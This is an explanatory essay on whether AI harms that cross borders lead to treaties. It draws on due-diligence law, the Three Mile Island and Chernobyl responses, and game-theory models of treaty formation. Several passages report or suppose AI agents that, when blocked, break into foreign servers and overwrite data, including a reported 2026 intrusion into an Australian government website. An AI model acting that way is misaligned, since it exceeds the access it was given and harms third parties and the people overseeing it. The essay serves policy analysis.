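# Do AI Harms That Cross Borders Lead to Treaties, and Contained Ones Only to National Law?

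## What does it mean for an AI harm to cross a border?

A common claim is that when a technology causes harm within one country, only that country's rules change, as happened after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, while harm that crosses borders leads to a treaty, as happened after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. If this is true, people who work on AI governance could use the location of the damage to judge whether an AI failure is likely to lead to a new national law or new international law.

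It is obvious when a radioactive cloud crosses a border, but harder to tell when harm from software does. For example, a hospital might use a locally made AI system to calculate drug doses. If a technician sets the system to read patients' weights in pounds, but the hospital records them in kilograms, patients get less than half the dose they need. The software, the mistake and the patients are all in one country. Harm could cross a border if a company used an AI agent, a system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, such as browsing the web or running code. The company tells its agent to collect prices from foreign websites. When one site blocks the agent, it breaks in through a weak point in the site's server, which is in another country, and overwrites part of a database. Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* reports a similar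 case from June 2026, in which an OpenAI agent working on a question about health spending broke into an Australian government website.

The hospital's error is a *contained harm*, because its cause and its damage are in the same country. The agent's intrusion is a *cross-border spillover*, in which an activity in one country causes damage in another. International lawyers call this transboundary harm. The source state is the country where the activity takes place or from which someone controls it, and the victim state is the country that suffers the damage.

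Suppose, though, that the technician did nothing wrong and the dosing error came with the software. Hospitals in thirty countries installed the same release, and all of them underdosed patients. This is *common-mode harm*, similar damage that arises separately in many countries because all use the same product, rather than spreading between them. Oweke's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* gives a real example. Cancer detection algorithms trained on patients in rich countries misdiagnose patients across the Global South, whose skin tones and disease profiles were missing from the training data.

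Common-mode harm differs from spillover in how it reaches its victims, even though the flawed code did leave its developer's country. The thirty hospitals chose the product, and each government could have required tests first or kept the product off its market. The owner of the attacked server had no such choice, and the victim state could at most have made such owners secure their servers better beforehand.

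A single general-purpose model can cause all three. One hospital may misconfigure it, a flaw in a new release may mislead doctors in thirty countries, and an agent running on the same model may break into a foreign server. Whether a harm is cross-border therefore depends on the event, not on where the AI system is sold.

Some harms can't be classified as contained or common-mode until someone investigates the cause. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, discusses a firm in Southeast Asia whose medical chatbot, built on an American company's openly available model, gives local patients bad advice. If the firm's own changes caused the error, the harm is contained. If the underlying model caused it, other firms that use the model probably have the same trouble, and the harm is common-mode. Tran avoids the problem with a wider definition, under which a harm is cross-border if its impacts,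 scale or causal chain extend beyond one state. That suits a study of compensation, where the victim may have to pursue a foreign company in either case. But it would also make almost every harm from an imported model cross-border, leaving very few AI cases on which to test a claim about contained harm.

### Four kinds of response

The other half of the popular claim, the part about rules, is just as loose. National law binds people and firms in one state. Regional law binds the members of a regional body, as the European Union's AI Act has done since it entered into force in August 2024. Then there are non-binding international rules: guidelines, standards or declarations that states agree on without a legal duty to obey, such as the AI principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, issued in 2019. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it under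 international law, and conventions and protocols are treaties too. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, describe the Framework Convention on AI, which the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024, as the first binding international treaty to address AI risks. (The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation, separate from the European Union.)

Writers on AI governance often group different kinds of response together. Oweke describes a patchwork of standards, resolutions, principles, summits, regional legislation and the Framework Convention, and complains that every piece is too narrow, too exclusive or unenforceable. That is a fair argument for better coordination at the United Nations, but such a list cannot test the popular claim. If a summit declaration counts as an international response, almost any widely reported harm will have one, and the claim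 that contained harms lead only to national law is trivially false. The AI Act is hard to classify because EU institutions passed it and it works inside the Union much as a statute does, but it also binds more than two dozen states. People can therefore call it domestic or international law depending on which conclusion they want to support. Unless researchers fix the categories before they look at the outcomes, they can classify any outcome to fit the claim.

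### Two claims, and what would refute them

The popular claim combines two claims. The *containment claim* is that a contained harm leads only to national rules. The *spillover claim* is that a harm that crosses borders leads to a treaty. Either could be true without the other. Neither covers common-mode harm, which should be counted separately because a defender of the popular claim could otherwise classify each case as contained or cross-border, depending on which supported the claim.

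One good case refutes the strict claim that contained harms lead only to national law. The harm's cause and damage must both lie in one country, and there must be evidence that lawmakers adopted a treaty or regional law because of it. Non-binding guidelines would also contradict the word "only", but they would be a weaker counterexample, since a defender could narrow the claim to say that contained harms never lead to *binding* rules beyond the nation.

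The spillover claim fails if serious damage crosses a border, states have ample time to react, and no treaty follows. This is hard to establish because a treaty may still come later. A treaty that follows a spillover confirms the claim only if the spillover helped cause it.

Most people who repeat the claim would probably accept it as a tendency, which a few exceptions wouldn't disprove. To test it, we can check whether harms that cross borders lead to treaties more often than contained harms that are otherwise similar. Four other differences between the two kinds of harm can skew this comparison.

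- Severity. Chernobyl was a far worse accident than Three Mile Island as well as one that crossed borders, so the famous pair cannot show which difference mattered.
- Publicity. Governments respond to what voters have heard about, and a modest accident on television may move them more than a larger one that nobody filmed.
- Time elapsed. Treaties usually take years. That no treaty has followed the agent intrusions of 2026 within a few months says very little.
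- Work already under way. The Council of Europe adopted its AI convention two years before those intrusions. Had the vote come in late 2026, it would have looked like a response to them.

The choice of cases also affects the answer. Anyone who starts from well-known treaties and looks back for an accident will nearly always find one. The count should also include the spillovers that led to no treaty, which people forget.

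### The duty to prevent harm abroad

A state may have a duty to prevent cross-border harm even without a treaty. Customary international law, the rules that states follow in practice and accept as legally binding, requires a state to take care that activities on its territory do not cause significant harm to other states. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's institute for disarmament research, traces this rule through the Trail Smelter arbitration over cross-border air pollution and the Corfu Channel case. In Corfu Channel, the International Court of Justice held that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. It follows from that judgment that the duty applies only if the state knows of the potential harm and has a realistic chance of preventing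 or reducing it. A state cannot be presumed to know of the harm just because the source is on its territory.

The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts that develops and codifies international law, set out the preventive side of the duty in a set of articles. They cover lawful activities that risk causing significant transboundary harm "through their physical consequences". The commentary expressly excludes activities that cause harm only in the state where they take place, so the articles don't cover the hospital's dosing error, however many patients it injures.

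"Significant" harm is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. It must have a real detrimental effect on something like health, property, industry or the environment, and that effect must be measurable by objective standards. Risk combines probability with magnitude, so it includes both a small chance of disaster and a high chance of lesser but still significant damage. It is judged by the danger that a properly informed observer saw or should have seen, even if the operator failed to notice it.

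The duty is one of *due diligence*, meaning that the source state must make a reasonable effort to prevent harm but does not guarantee the result. It must take all appropriate measures, including legislation and enforcement, and keep looking for activities that might be dangerous. States at risk have a right to be consulted but no veto. If harm occurs anyway, the source state has breached the duty only if its own conduct fell short. The International Law Commission cites the Swiss government's admission, after the Sandoz company polluted the Rhine in 1986, that it had lacked due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry.

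The articles are not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), who led the drafting as the Commission's Special Rapporteur, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly only "took note" of them. In July 2015, the Commission's page on the *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* listed no UN treaty based on the articles. By then, states had had a ready-made text on cross-border harm in general for fourteen years and had not turned it into binding law. This is weak evidence against the spillover claim, which concerns particular harms, but it suggests that a shared legal principle is not enough to produce a treaty.

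### Does the duty reach AI?

*'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2023), a chapter written in 2021, discusses due diligence obligations for AI. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, extended the argument to AI agents in *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a 2025 post on the law and policy forum Just Security. The Partnership writes that international law "arguably" obliges states to take care when they allow developers to build or deploy agents on their territory. The duty would protect foreign governments, companies and individuals, and would cover both malfunction and misuse.

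The same post concedes three weaknesses: an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state, state responsibility usually concerns foreseeable harm, and no central authority enforces the rules. The first is less serious than it looks, because a due diligence claim requires only that the state failed to supervise those who ran the agent, not that the state itself attacked anyone. The second is weaker now than it was in 2025. Under the 2001 commentary, an activity can become legally risky as knowledge grows, and after the intrusions of 2026 a properly informed observer could hardly call another one unthinkable. The third weakness, the lack of a central enforcer, still applies.

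The phrase "physical consequences" is harder to apply. According to the International Law Commission, the harm must follow from the activity's physical quality through a natural law, not from an intervening policy decision. In its example, a weapons stockpile counts because it might explode, not because someone might decide to use the weapons. An AI agent that shuts down a foreign chemical plant's cooling system and starts a fire has at least caused physical damage. An agent that overwrites a database has changed the state of some memory chips, which a lawyer might or might not call physical. An agent that copies confidential files has left the originals unchanged. Tran mentions an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT falsely linked to a bribery scandal, a cross-border harm to reputation that involved no physical damage. The agent's own choice of action is also hard to classify, since it resembles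 neither an explosion nor a government's decision to go to war.

However, the Commission added the physical test to keep its subject manageable by excluding harm from monetary and socio-economic policy. It did not single out software. The Corfu Channel formula also refers to other states' rights without mentioning physical damage. Much therefore depends on whether the 2001 articles state the whole duty or only one branch of it. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, put this question to the Commission, of which he is a member. He suggested treating the no-harm rule as the broad foundation, the prevention principle as its elaboration for the environment, and due diligence as the standard for judging whether a state complied. He left open whether due diligence extends beyond environmental harm and beyond territory.

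States have agreed on less about digital harms. UNIDIR reports that a UN expert group adopted a norm in 2015 that states should not knowingly allow wrongful cyber acts from their territory. The norm is voluntary, though some governments argue that it reflects a binding rule. A 2021 report added that a state "knows" once it is aware of the act or has received notice in good faith, and that it has no duty to monitor all digital activity. Under the 2001 approach, the source state of the invented price-collecting agent should have asked in advance whether such agents were dangerous. The cyber norm may not have called for any action until someone told the state about the break-in.

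Some writers look for ways around the physical test, such as focusing on AI harms that are already physical. The 2025 preprint *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers via Transboundary Harm* uses data on 247 data centre projects to estimate their environmental effects across borders. This approach may bring the data centres within the duty, but it doesn't cover harms caused by the models running in them. Druzin and colleagues rely instead on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which tells states not to postpone protection against grave harm for lack of scientific certainty. They conclude that states must already regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, though they grant that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact contours. The International Court of Justice gave precaution some support in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change.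 According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, the Court treated precaution as part of due diligence and required stricter conduct as the possible harm becomes more likely and more serious. The opinion concerned the environment, and applying precaution to AI is Druzin and colleagues' own step.

The climate opinion offers only a loose analogy for common-mode harm. According to a University of Auckland commentary, the Court held that an activity that is insignificant on its own can still trigger the duty if the sum of such activities creates the risk. But greenhouse gases from many sources combine into one harm, whereas a flawed model is a single source that causes harm in many places, and in each of them a local buyer decided to use it.

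Human rights law can apply to an AI harm whether or not the harm crosses a border. García Salamanca explains in *State Obligations in the Digital Age* that a 2026 report by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights treats due diligence over AI as an obligation of states, not merely as good practice for companies. States owe such duties to their own residents, so the misdosed patients in the first case may have a claim under an existing treaty even though no other country was involved. The containment claim is therefore about which *new* rules a harm leads to, not about existing international law that may already apply.

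The Commission took up due diligence as a topic of its own in 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings to lead the work. In her lecture *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*, Ridings (2026) observed that scholars have moved from seeing due diligence as an obligation in its own right to seeing it as a standard of conduct attached to some other obligation. If they are right, anyone who says a government was careless about AI must first identify the obligation it was careless about. Her first report, published in 2026, takes no firm position on the question, so governments had to deal with that year's intrusions without an agreed answer.

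## Why did Three Mile Island change national rules while Chernobyl produced treaties?

Chernobyl was more severe than Three Mile Island, and its radiation spread farther. States had also begun to draw up international guidelines on nuclear emergencies in the seven years between the two accidents, so treaty negotiators in 1986 already had texts to work from.

### New rules in the United States

Early on 28 March 1979, a minor fault at a reactor on Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg in Pennsylvania, caused a relief valve to open and then stick open, letting cooling water escape. No instrument in the control room clearly showed the valve's position or how much water still covered the fuel. The operators relied on the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates pressure in the cooling system. That level was high, so they worried that the reactor had too much water when it had too little.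 About half of the core melted, but nobody knew this until engineers examined the debris years later.

Very little radioactivity escaped from Three Mile Island. In *Three Mile Island*, Walker (2004) reports that three federal agencies estimated that the most exposed person outside the plant received less than 100 millirems, roughly what natural sources deliver in a year. The agencies expected about one extra cancer death among everyone living within fifty miles. Walker worked as a historian at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, but he also records objections to these figures. Chauncey Kepford, a chemist who represented an anti-nuclear group, told a congressional subcommittee that hundreds or even thousands might die, because the largest exposures had occurred beyond the range of the fixed monitors. Officials replied that aircraft had followed the plume until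 its radiation faded to background levels. Whoever was right, the cause and all the known damage were inside the United States.

President Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Seven months after the accident, it reported that the equipment was good enough to have kept the fault minor if people had not made it worse. Operators had received shallow training, and companies had ignored warnings. In 1977 a similar chain of events had begun at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, but an operator closed a second valve in time. Neither the manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, nor the NRC made sure that operators elsewhere learned from it.

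The NRC made many changes in response to these findings and its own investigations. It installed a dedicated telephone line from every operating plant to its headquarters, expanded the programme that stationed its inspectors at the plants, tightened the licensing of senior operators and opened an office to look for warning signs in operating data. It also told plant owners and local governments to plan for direct exposure within about ten miles of a reactor and for contaminated food within about fifty. From August 1980 it would not license a new plant without a satisfactory emergency plan. The Kemeny Commission had recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but Carter kept the existing structure and strengthened the chairman's powers.

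The utilities realised that a serious accident at one badly run plant could ruin every other company with a reactor, so in January 1980 they opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect and rate one another's plants, with a budget of $11 million a year. The institute relied on pressure from other executives, a method that one scholar called "management by embarrassment". In 1987, operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were found to be routinely sleeping on duty, and the institute then pressed the owner's board into replacing the company's top management.

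### Guidelines between the accidents

Three years after Three Mile Island, work also began at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that promotes civil nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. In February 1982 the Agency's Board of Governors asked for a group of experts to study how states could help each other in a nuclear accident. The group met that June and July, and its recommendations led to two sets of guidelines.

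The first was the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (INFCIRC/310, 1984). It offers ready-made terms for one state to help another. The state that asks for help directs the operation on its own territory, reimburses the costs and protects the helpers from liability. Governments could copy the terms into an agreement with their neighbours or accept them during an emergency. Neither step obliged a government to request or provide assistance.

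The second set, the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), or INFCIRC/321, deals with radioactive releases that cross a border. Experts and observers from nineteen states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, took part in the meetings. They proposed that neighbours agree in advance which events to report, keep contact points open around the clock, rehearse emergencies together and prepare to evacuate people across the border if that was the safest route. This set too was voluntary, saying only that neighbouring states "may wish to consider" such arrangements.

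The most direct evidence that Three Mile Island led to the guidelines is a 1990s account of the International Atomic Energy Agency's emergency system. It states that the accident prompted the Agency to re-evaluate that system and issue guidelines on exchanging information and cooperating. Neither set of guidelines mentions the accident. Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* says that Three Mile Island and especially Chernobyl persuaded governments to give the Agency a larger role in nuclear safety, but does not mention the guidelines in that remark. Fischer's judgement carries some weight because he helped negotiate the Agency's statute and then worked there for more than two decades. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, also credited the accident with encouraging international work on reactor safety.

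International work on nuclear emergencies began before Three Mile Island. According to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, a 1987 article in the IAEA's Bulletin, the Agency had had a plan for helping states after radiation accidents since 1959. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden signed an emergency assistance agreement with the Agency in 1963, and in 1967 it circulated model agreements. European states had been signing bilateral agreements on notification and assistance since 1977, two years before the accident. Three Mile Island therefore probably revived and sped up existing work rather than started it. For that reason, and because the guidelines were not binding, it is a weak counterexample to the claim that contained harms lead only to national law.

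Diplomats responded to the accident in Pennsylvania by planning for radiation that crosses borders, partly to guard against what the next accident might do. Another reason was that an accident could damage the nuclear industry's reputation in other countries even if its radiation did not reach them. A speaker in the United Nations General Assembly warned that "safety failures anywhere in the world will affect nuclear power everywhere" (United Nations, 1982). American utilities had already concluded that a safety failure at one of them would affect the others.

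Sources agree less on how much the accident slowed nuclear power abroad. A think tank commentary, CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), cites a statistical analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide. Other evidence gives reason for caution about that figure. Visualizing Energy's *Global nuclear reactor construction starts and duration, 1949-2023* gives an average of about nineteen new starts a year from the mid-1960s through the early 1980s and places the collapse after that, although an average over so long a period could hide a fall near its end. Other statistical work, on 31 countries, found a worldwide effect on construction starts after Chernobyl and none after Three Mile Island. The American industry was also in trouble before the accident. Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out in *Three Mile Island*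 that 40 percent of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before it. Even if the accident did reduce orders abroad, buyers in other countries can lose confidence in a technology without their governments agreeing on any rules.

### Two treaties in five months

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test and burned for days. The Soviet government told its neighbours nothing. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than a thousand kilometres away. Staff first suspected a leak at their own plant, but once they had ruled that out, the wind direction pointed to the Soviet Union. Moscow announced an accident that evening in a few sentences. By then other governments had lost two days when they could have tested milk or advised farmers to keep their cows indoors.

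The legal response to Chernobyl was fast. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) reports that on 21 May, less than four weeks after the explosion, the Board called for government experts to draft one agreement on early notification and another on assistance. Watanabe writes that experts from 62 countries finished both drafts within five weeks, by mid-August. The Agency's General Conference adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion, which a later IAEA overview calls a very short time. The notification treaty took effect a month later and the assistance treaty in February 1987.

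The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) applies when an accident has caused, or may cause, "an international transboundary release that could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The 1985 guidelines used almost the same test, including the words "radiological safety significance", so the convention's negotiators had clearly read them. The two texts differ mainly in what a state has to do once an accident meets the test.

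| | IAEA guidelines, 1985 | Early Notification Convention, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release that has crossed or might cross a border and could matter for radiological safety | Nearly the same, with the added words "for another State" |
| Duty to notify | Neighbouring states may agree to notify each other | The source state must at once notify the IAEA and every state that the release does or may physically affect |
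| Information to share | The plant, the accident, the release, the weather, monitoring results and protective measures | Much the same list |
| Joint planning | Shared plans, exercises and cross-border evacuation | No duty; states may make separate arrangements |
| Disputes | No procedure | Arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless a state opts out |

The Convention therefore turned one part of the guidelines, warning other states, into a binding duty, but left out much of the rest, such as joint evacuation drills. It also covers states that are not neighbours, which the guidelines did not. Under the Convention, the Soviet Union would have had to notify Sweden, even though Sweden did not border Soviet Ukraine.

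A weakness of the new duty is that the source state is the first to judge whether a release may cross a border. Some governments complained that this would allow the same delay as in 1986. The Convention's list of facilities and activities also leaves out nuclear weapons. Most states that had them did not want to have to reveal minor weapons accidents, but the five nuclear powers announced that they would voluntarily apply the Convention to all their nuclear activities.

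The border test also makes the distinction between contained and cross-border harm part of the Convention itself. States would have no treaty duty to report another Three Mile Island if nobody expected a significant release to reach another country. In such cases, the IAEA text provides only that states "may notify".

### A treaty on safety at home

A warning helps a neighbour limit the damage from an accident but does not prevent one. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, deals with prevention. It requires each member to have national safety laws and a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power, to assess reactor sites and to prepare emergency plans. Each member must also report regularly to the others, who review and question its record. The Kemeny Commission had examined the same subjects in the United States. The treaty applies even to reactors thousands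 of kilometres from the nearest border.

The preamble, which appears in *Nuclear Safety* (2019), gives the possible cross-border effects of nuclear accidents as the reason for an international treaty on such domestic matters. States gave up little control, committing only to the application of fundamental safety principles "rather than of detailed safety standards", in what the text calls an "incentive" convention. The convention creates no international inspectors with power to close a reactor and no penalties for running an unsafe one.

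That limited bargain took eight years, compared with five months for the duty to notify. The difference makes sense because reporting an accident causes a government some embarrassment, while safety standards can force it to rebuild or close power stations it depends on. So a harm that crosses borders may quickly produce a treaty on the easiest part of the problem and leave the rest for later. States justified the 1994 Convention by the danger to neighbouring countries, but it mainly protects the people who live next to the reactor, so it is not a rule about cross-border harm alone.

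### Other explanations

Fallout from a nuclear accident had crossed borders before Chernobyl. In October 1957, a reactor at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, caught fire while producing material for British nuclear weapons. Fallout drifted over England and parts of continental Europe. The authorities stopped the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres around the plant and poured it away. By the usual estimates, Windscale released roughly a thousand times as much radioactive iodine as Three Mile Island, and Chernobyl released about a thousand times as much as Windscale.

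No general treaty on notification followed for 29 years. States adopted the Nordic agreement in 1963 and two treaties on compensation for nuclear damage, in Paris in 1960 and Vienna in 1963, but nothing in Watanabe's history connects any of them to the fire, and the Vienna treaty did not take effect until 1977. States planning to build reactors had good reason to settle who would pay for an accident whether or not one had happened. Windscale therefore counts against the simple spillover claim. It is weaker evidence against a version limited to serious damage abroad, because the doses on the continent were small.

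In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, fell out of orbit and scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada. An existing treaty, the 1972 Liability Convention, already required the state that launches a space object to pay for the damage it does on the ground. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million. The UN General Assembly adopted principles for nuclear power in space in 1992, but they are non-binding. An existing treaty can reduce the pressure for a new one, so counting only new treaties misses part of the response to cross-border harm.

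In an article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 113* (2025), Alexander Gilbert calls the Cosmos 954 crash the first test of space law's liability rules and a contributing factor in both conventions of 1986. The text of the Early Notification Convention fits the second claim, since it covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located" and, separately, radioactive power sources in space objects. Even so, there was no convention until after Chernobyl, eight years after the crash. The crash may also have encouraged the IAEA's work in the early 1980s, which is another reason not to attribute the guidelines to Three Mile Island alone.

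Drafts that already existed help explain how negotiators could finish the 1986 treaties in five weeks, but they cannot explain why governments decided to negotiate after an accident that crossed borders. The guidelines on reportable events had been available since January 1985 and were still voluntary when the Chernobyl reactor exploded. An article in the IAEA Bulletin argued for turning the existing guidance into binding law because countries had applied it unevenly. One of the precedents it cited was the legislation the United States had passed after Three Mile Island, so the national response to a contained accident became a small part of the case for a treaty.

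Soviet secrecy explains more, at least about the subject of the first convention. If Moscow had warned its neighbours on the first day, their milk would still have been contaminated, but a treaty on notification would have seemed less urgent. Yet secrecy alone did not lead to a treaty in 1957, when the British government withheld the full report of its inquiry into the Windscale fire. Secrecy is also hard to treat as a rival to the border explanation, because people in other countries need a warning only when the radiation is heading towards them. Their governments cannot secure that warning by changing their own laws, which is one reason states make treaties.

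Severity is the remaining explanation and the hardest to rule out. Windscale and Cosmos 954 don't settle the matter, because both did far less damage than Chernobyl. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan is a partial test, because it is the only other nuclear accident with the highest rating on the international scale, yet most of its fallout landed in Japan or the Pacific. In 2015 the members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety considered a Swiss proposal to strengthen the treaty but settled for a non-binding declaration. This suggests that severity without heavy damage abroad is not enough to produce a treaty, although states already had the conventions of 1986 and 1994 and so had less need of a new one.

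## When does a state need a treaty to deal with a harm?

The United States could retrain its own reactor operators after Three Mile Island, but Sweden needed Moscow's cooperation to get an earlier warning of an accident like Chernobyl. Economists explain such differences by asking who pays for a safeguard and who benefits from it. On their account, a treaty may be unnecessary for a harm that crosses a border and necessary for one that stays within a country.

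### A bargain between two states

Suppose a safeguard costs state A 10 units of money and saves it 12 in damage. A pays for the safeguard without help from abroad, because it comes out 2 ahead. That remains true if the safeguard also saves a neighbouring state, B, another 12. The harm crosses the border, but B needs no treaty because A prevents the harm out of self-interest.

Now suppose the safeguard costs 10 and saves A only 4 but saves B 12. A would lose 6 by paying for it, so A does nothing, although the safeguard would save the two of them 16 in total. B's loss is an *externality*, a cost that falls on someone other than the party whose decision causes it. B can solve the problem by paying A to adopt the safeguard. Any payment above 6 makes the safeguard worthwhile for A, and any payment below 12 leaves B better off. At a payment of 9, each gains 3.

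The need for a deal therefore depends on how the damage is divided between the two countries. A source state that suffers heavily itself may do enough without one, but a state has little reason to act if its activity hurts mainly foreigners. Chernobyl fits this pattern. The Soviet Union suffered badly from the explosion and had strong reasons of its own to make its reactors safer. A prompt warning would have helped mainly other countries and embarrassed Moscow, and the first treaty dealt with early warning.

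The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient deal whoever holds the rights. Within a country, a court can enforce that deal. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Scott Barrett (1999), an economist who has long studied environmental treaties, points out that no third party can effectively enforce a deal between states. If state B pays state A to build a safeguard, A might take the money and never build it. A treaty must therefore be *self-enforcing*, meaning that each member does better by staying in and complying than by leaving. Two neighbours can often manage this, since B can pay in instalments and stop if A stops. Barrett expects regional problems to be easier to solve because they involve few countries, and neighbours deal with each other often enough to reward cooperation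 and retaliate against breaches.

### Ten states that harm one another

The incentives get worse with more states. Suppose ten states all harm one another, as countries do when they pollute the same air. Each can spend 10 to reduce the harm it causes, which saves every state 3, including itself. If all ten act, each saves 30 and spends 10, for a net gain of 20.

Yet each state does better by not acting. A state that acts spends 10 to save itself 3, which leaves it 7 worse off whatever the others do. If the other nine act, it gains 20 by joining them and 27 by not joining. The same is true for all ten, so none of them acts and each gains nothing. Game theorists call this a *prisoners' dilemma*. Exchanging promises doesn't help, because a state still saves 7 by breaking its promise.

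Barrett's *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation* (2016) uses a model in which acting can be worthwhile for a group of states but not for the state that acts. Ruhr University Bochum (2021) sets out the model in lecture slides of the same title. Let *N* be the number of states and *b* the benefit that a state gets from its own action, as a fraction of the cost. The dilemma arises whenever *bN* > 1 > *b*. In the example, *b* is 0.3 and *bN* is 3.

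Each state first decides whether to join the treaty. The members then choose together whether to act, and the outsiders choose for themselves. Outsiders never act, for the reason just given. Three members wouldn't act either, since each would spend 10 to receive 9. Four members would each receive 12 and gain 2. None of the four would leave, because the other three would then stop acting and its own gain would fall from 2 to 0. But a fifth state would gain only 5 by joining, compared with 12 by staying out. The treaty therefore has four members, the smallest whole number above 1/*b*. Its members gain 2 each, the six outsiders gain 12 each, and the total is 80 out of a possible 200.

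Higher stakes do not fix this. In this model, every state joins the treaty when there is hardly anything to gain from it. If each action saved every state 6 instead of 3, two members would be enough to keep the treaty going, and the combined gain would be 100 out of a possible 500. If each action saved every state only 1.1, all ten states would have to join, and they would, for a combined gain of 10.

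A treaty may follow a cross-border harm and still require little more than its members would have done anyway. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) discusses the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, which required European states to cut sulphur emissions by 30 percent from 1980 levels. Most of the states that signed had already met the target or were close to it when they adopted the treaty. This complicates any test of the claim that cross-border harms lead to treaties.

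In some respects, the model makes cooperation harder than it is in reality. It assumes that states are identical and interact only once, whereas real governments deal with each other repeatedly and can punish one another later. Barrett doubts that repeated interaction helps much with global problems, because states that punish a cheat by polluting more also hurt themselves and will be tempted to renegotiate. The Bochum slides also note that people in laboratory experiments do not behave as the theory predicts. Many are conditional cooperators, who contribute if they expect others to. Governments answerable to voters and industries may not be as generous.

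### Making it costly to stay out

To attract more than four members, a treaty has to change what a state gets by staying outside. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, banned trade in those chemicals between members and non-members. To see how such a ban can work, suppose that members in the ten-state example refuse to trade with outsiders, and that each side loses 2 for every broken trading relationship. If nine states have joined, the last one gets 20 by joining. If it stays out, it gets 27 in free protection but loses 18 in trade, which leaves it with 9, so it joins.

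The threat of a trade ban works only after enough states have joined. With six members, the next state gains 5 by joining and 6 by staying out. With seven, it gains 10 by joining and 7 by staying out, so the remaining states join too. A treaty can therefore delay the ban until it has enough members. Anomaly (2009), in *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book of the same name, writes that the Montreal sanctions worked this way, applying once a quorum of countries had signed.

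Payments alone help less than the two-state bargain suggests. Barrett concludes that payments between states have virtually no effect on the cooperation a self-enforcing treaty can sustain, because someone must then enforce the payments. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries paid poorer ones to take part, which turned the problem of cutting emissions into the problem of getting rich countries to pay. An older success, the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911, combined several tools. Barrett's *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century* says the treaty changed states' incentives by banning seal hunting at sea, redistributing the catch, enforcing participation and compliance, and deterring newcomers.

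Outsiders may not believe the threat of a trade ban, because a member that cuts off three outsiders in the example loses 6 itself. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, accepts that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. Anomaly finds it plausible that sanctions helped the Montreal Protocol succeed where the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases failed, but calls that explanation incomplete. Industry also had fairly cheap substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals, while replacing fossil fuels was expensive. Cheap substitutes probably made the sanctions more effective too, since a mild threat is enough when compliance costs little.

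### Adding efforts together

In the ten-state example, each country's effort counts the same and the efforts add up. That is one *aggregation technology*, the economists' term for the way in which separate efforts combine into the protection that everyone receives. If state 1 makes an effort *x*₁, state 2 an effort *x*₂ and so on, the total protection *G* can take three simple forms:

- Sum: *G* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ. A tonne of greenhouse gas does the same damage wherever it comes from.
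- Minimum: *G* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ). The economist Jack Hirshleifer gave the example of a dike around a circular island, where the lowest stretch determines how safe everyone is.
- Maximum: *G* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ). The best research effort makes the breakthrough for everyone, and the others add nothing.

If three states make efforts of 5, 5 and 1, protection is 11 when the efforts are added together, 1 when the smallest effort sets it and 5 when the largest does. The way efforts combine, called the aggregation technology, also determines whether states have a reason to hold back. In the table, acting costs each of ten states 10, and each gains 20 if all ten act.

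| Technology | What each state receives | Its gain if it alone holds back | What happens without a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 for every state that acts | 27 | Nobody acts |
| Minimum | 30 if all ten act, otherwise nothing | 0 | All act if each trusts the rest to do so |
| Maximum | 30 as soon as one state acts | 30 | One state acts and the others pay nothing |

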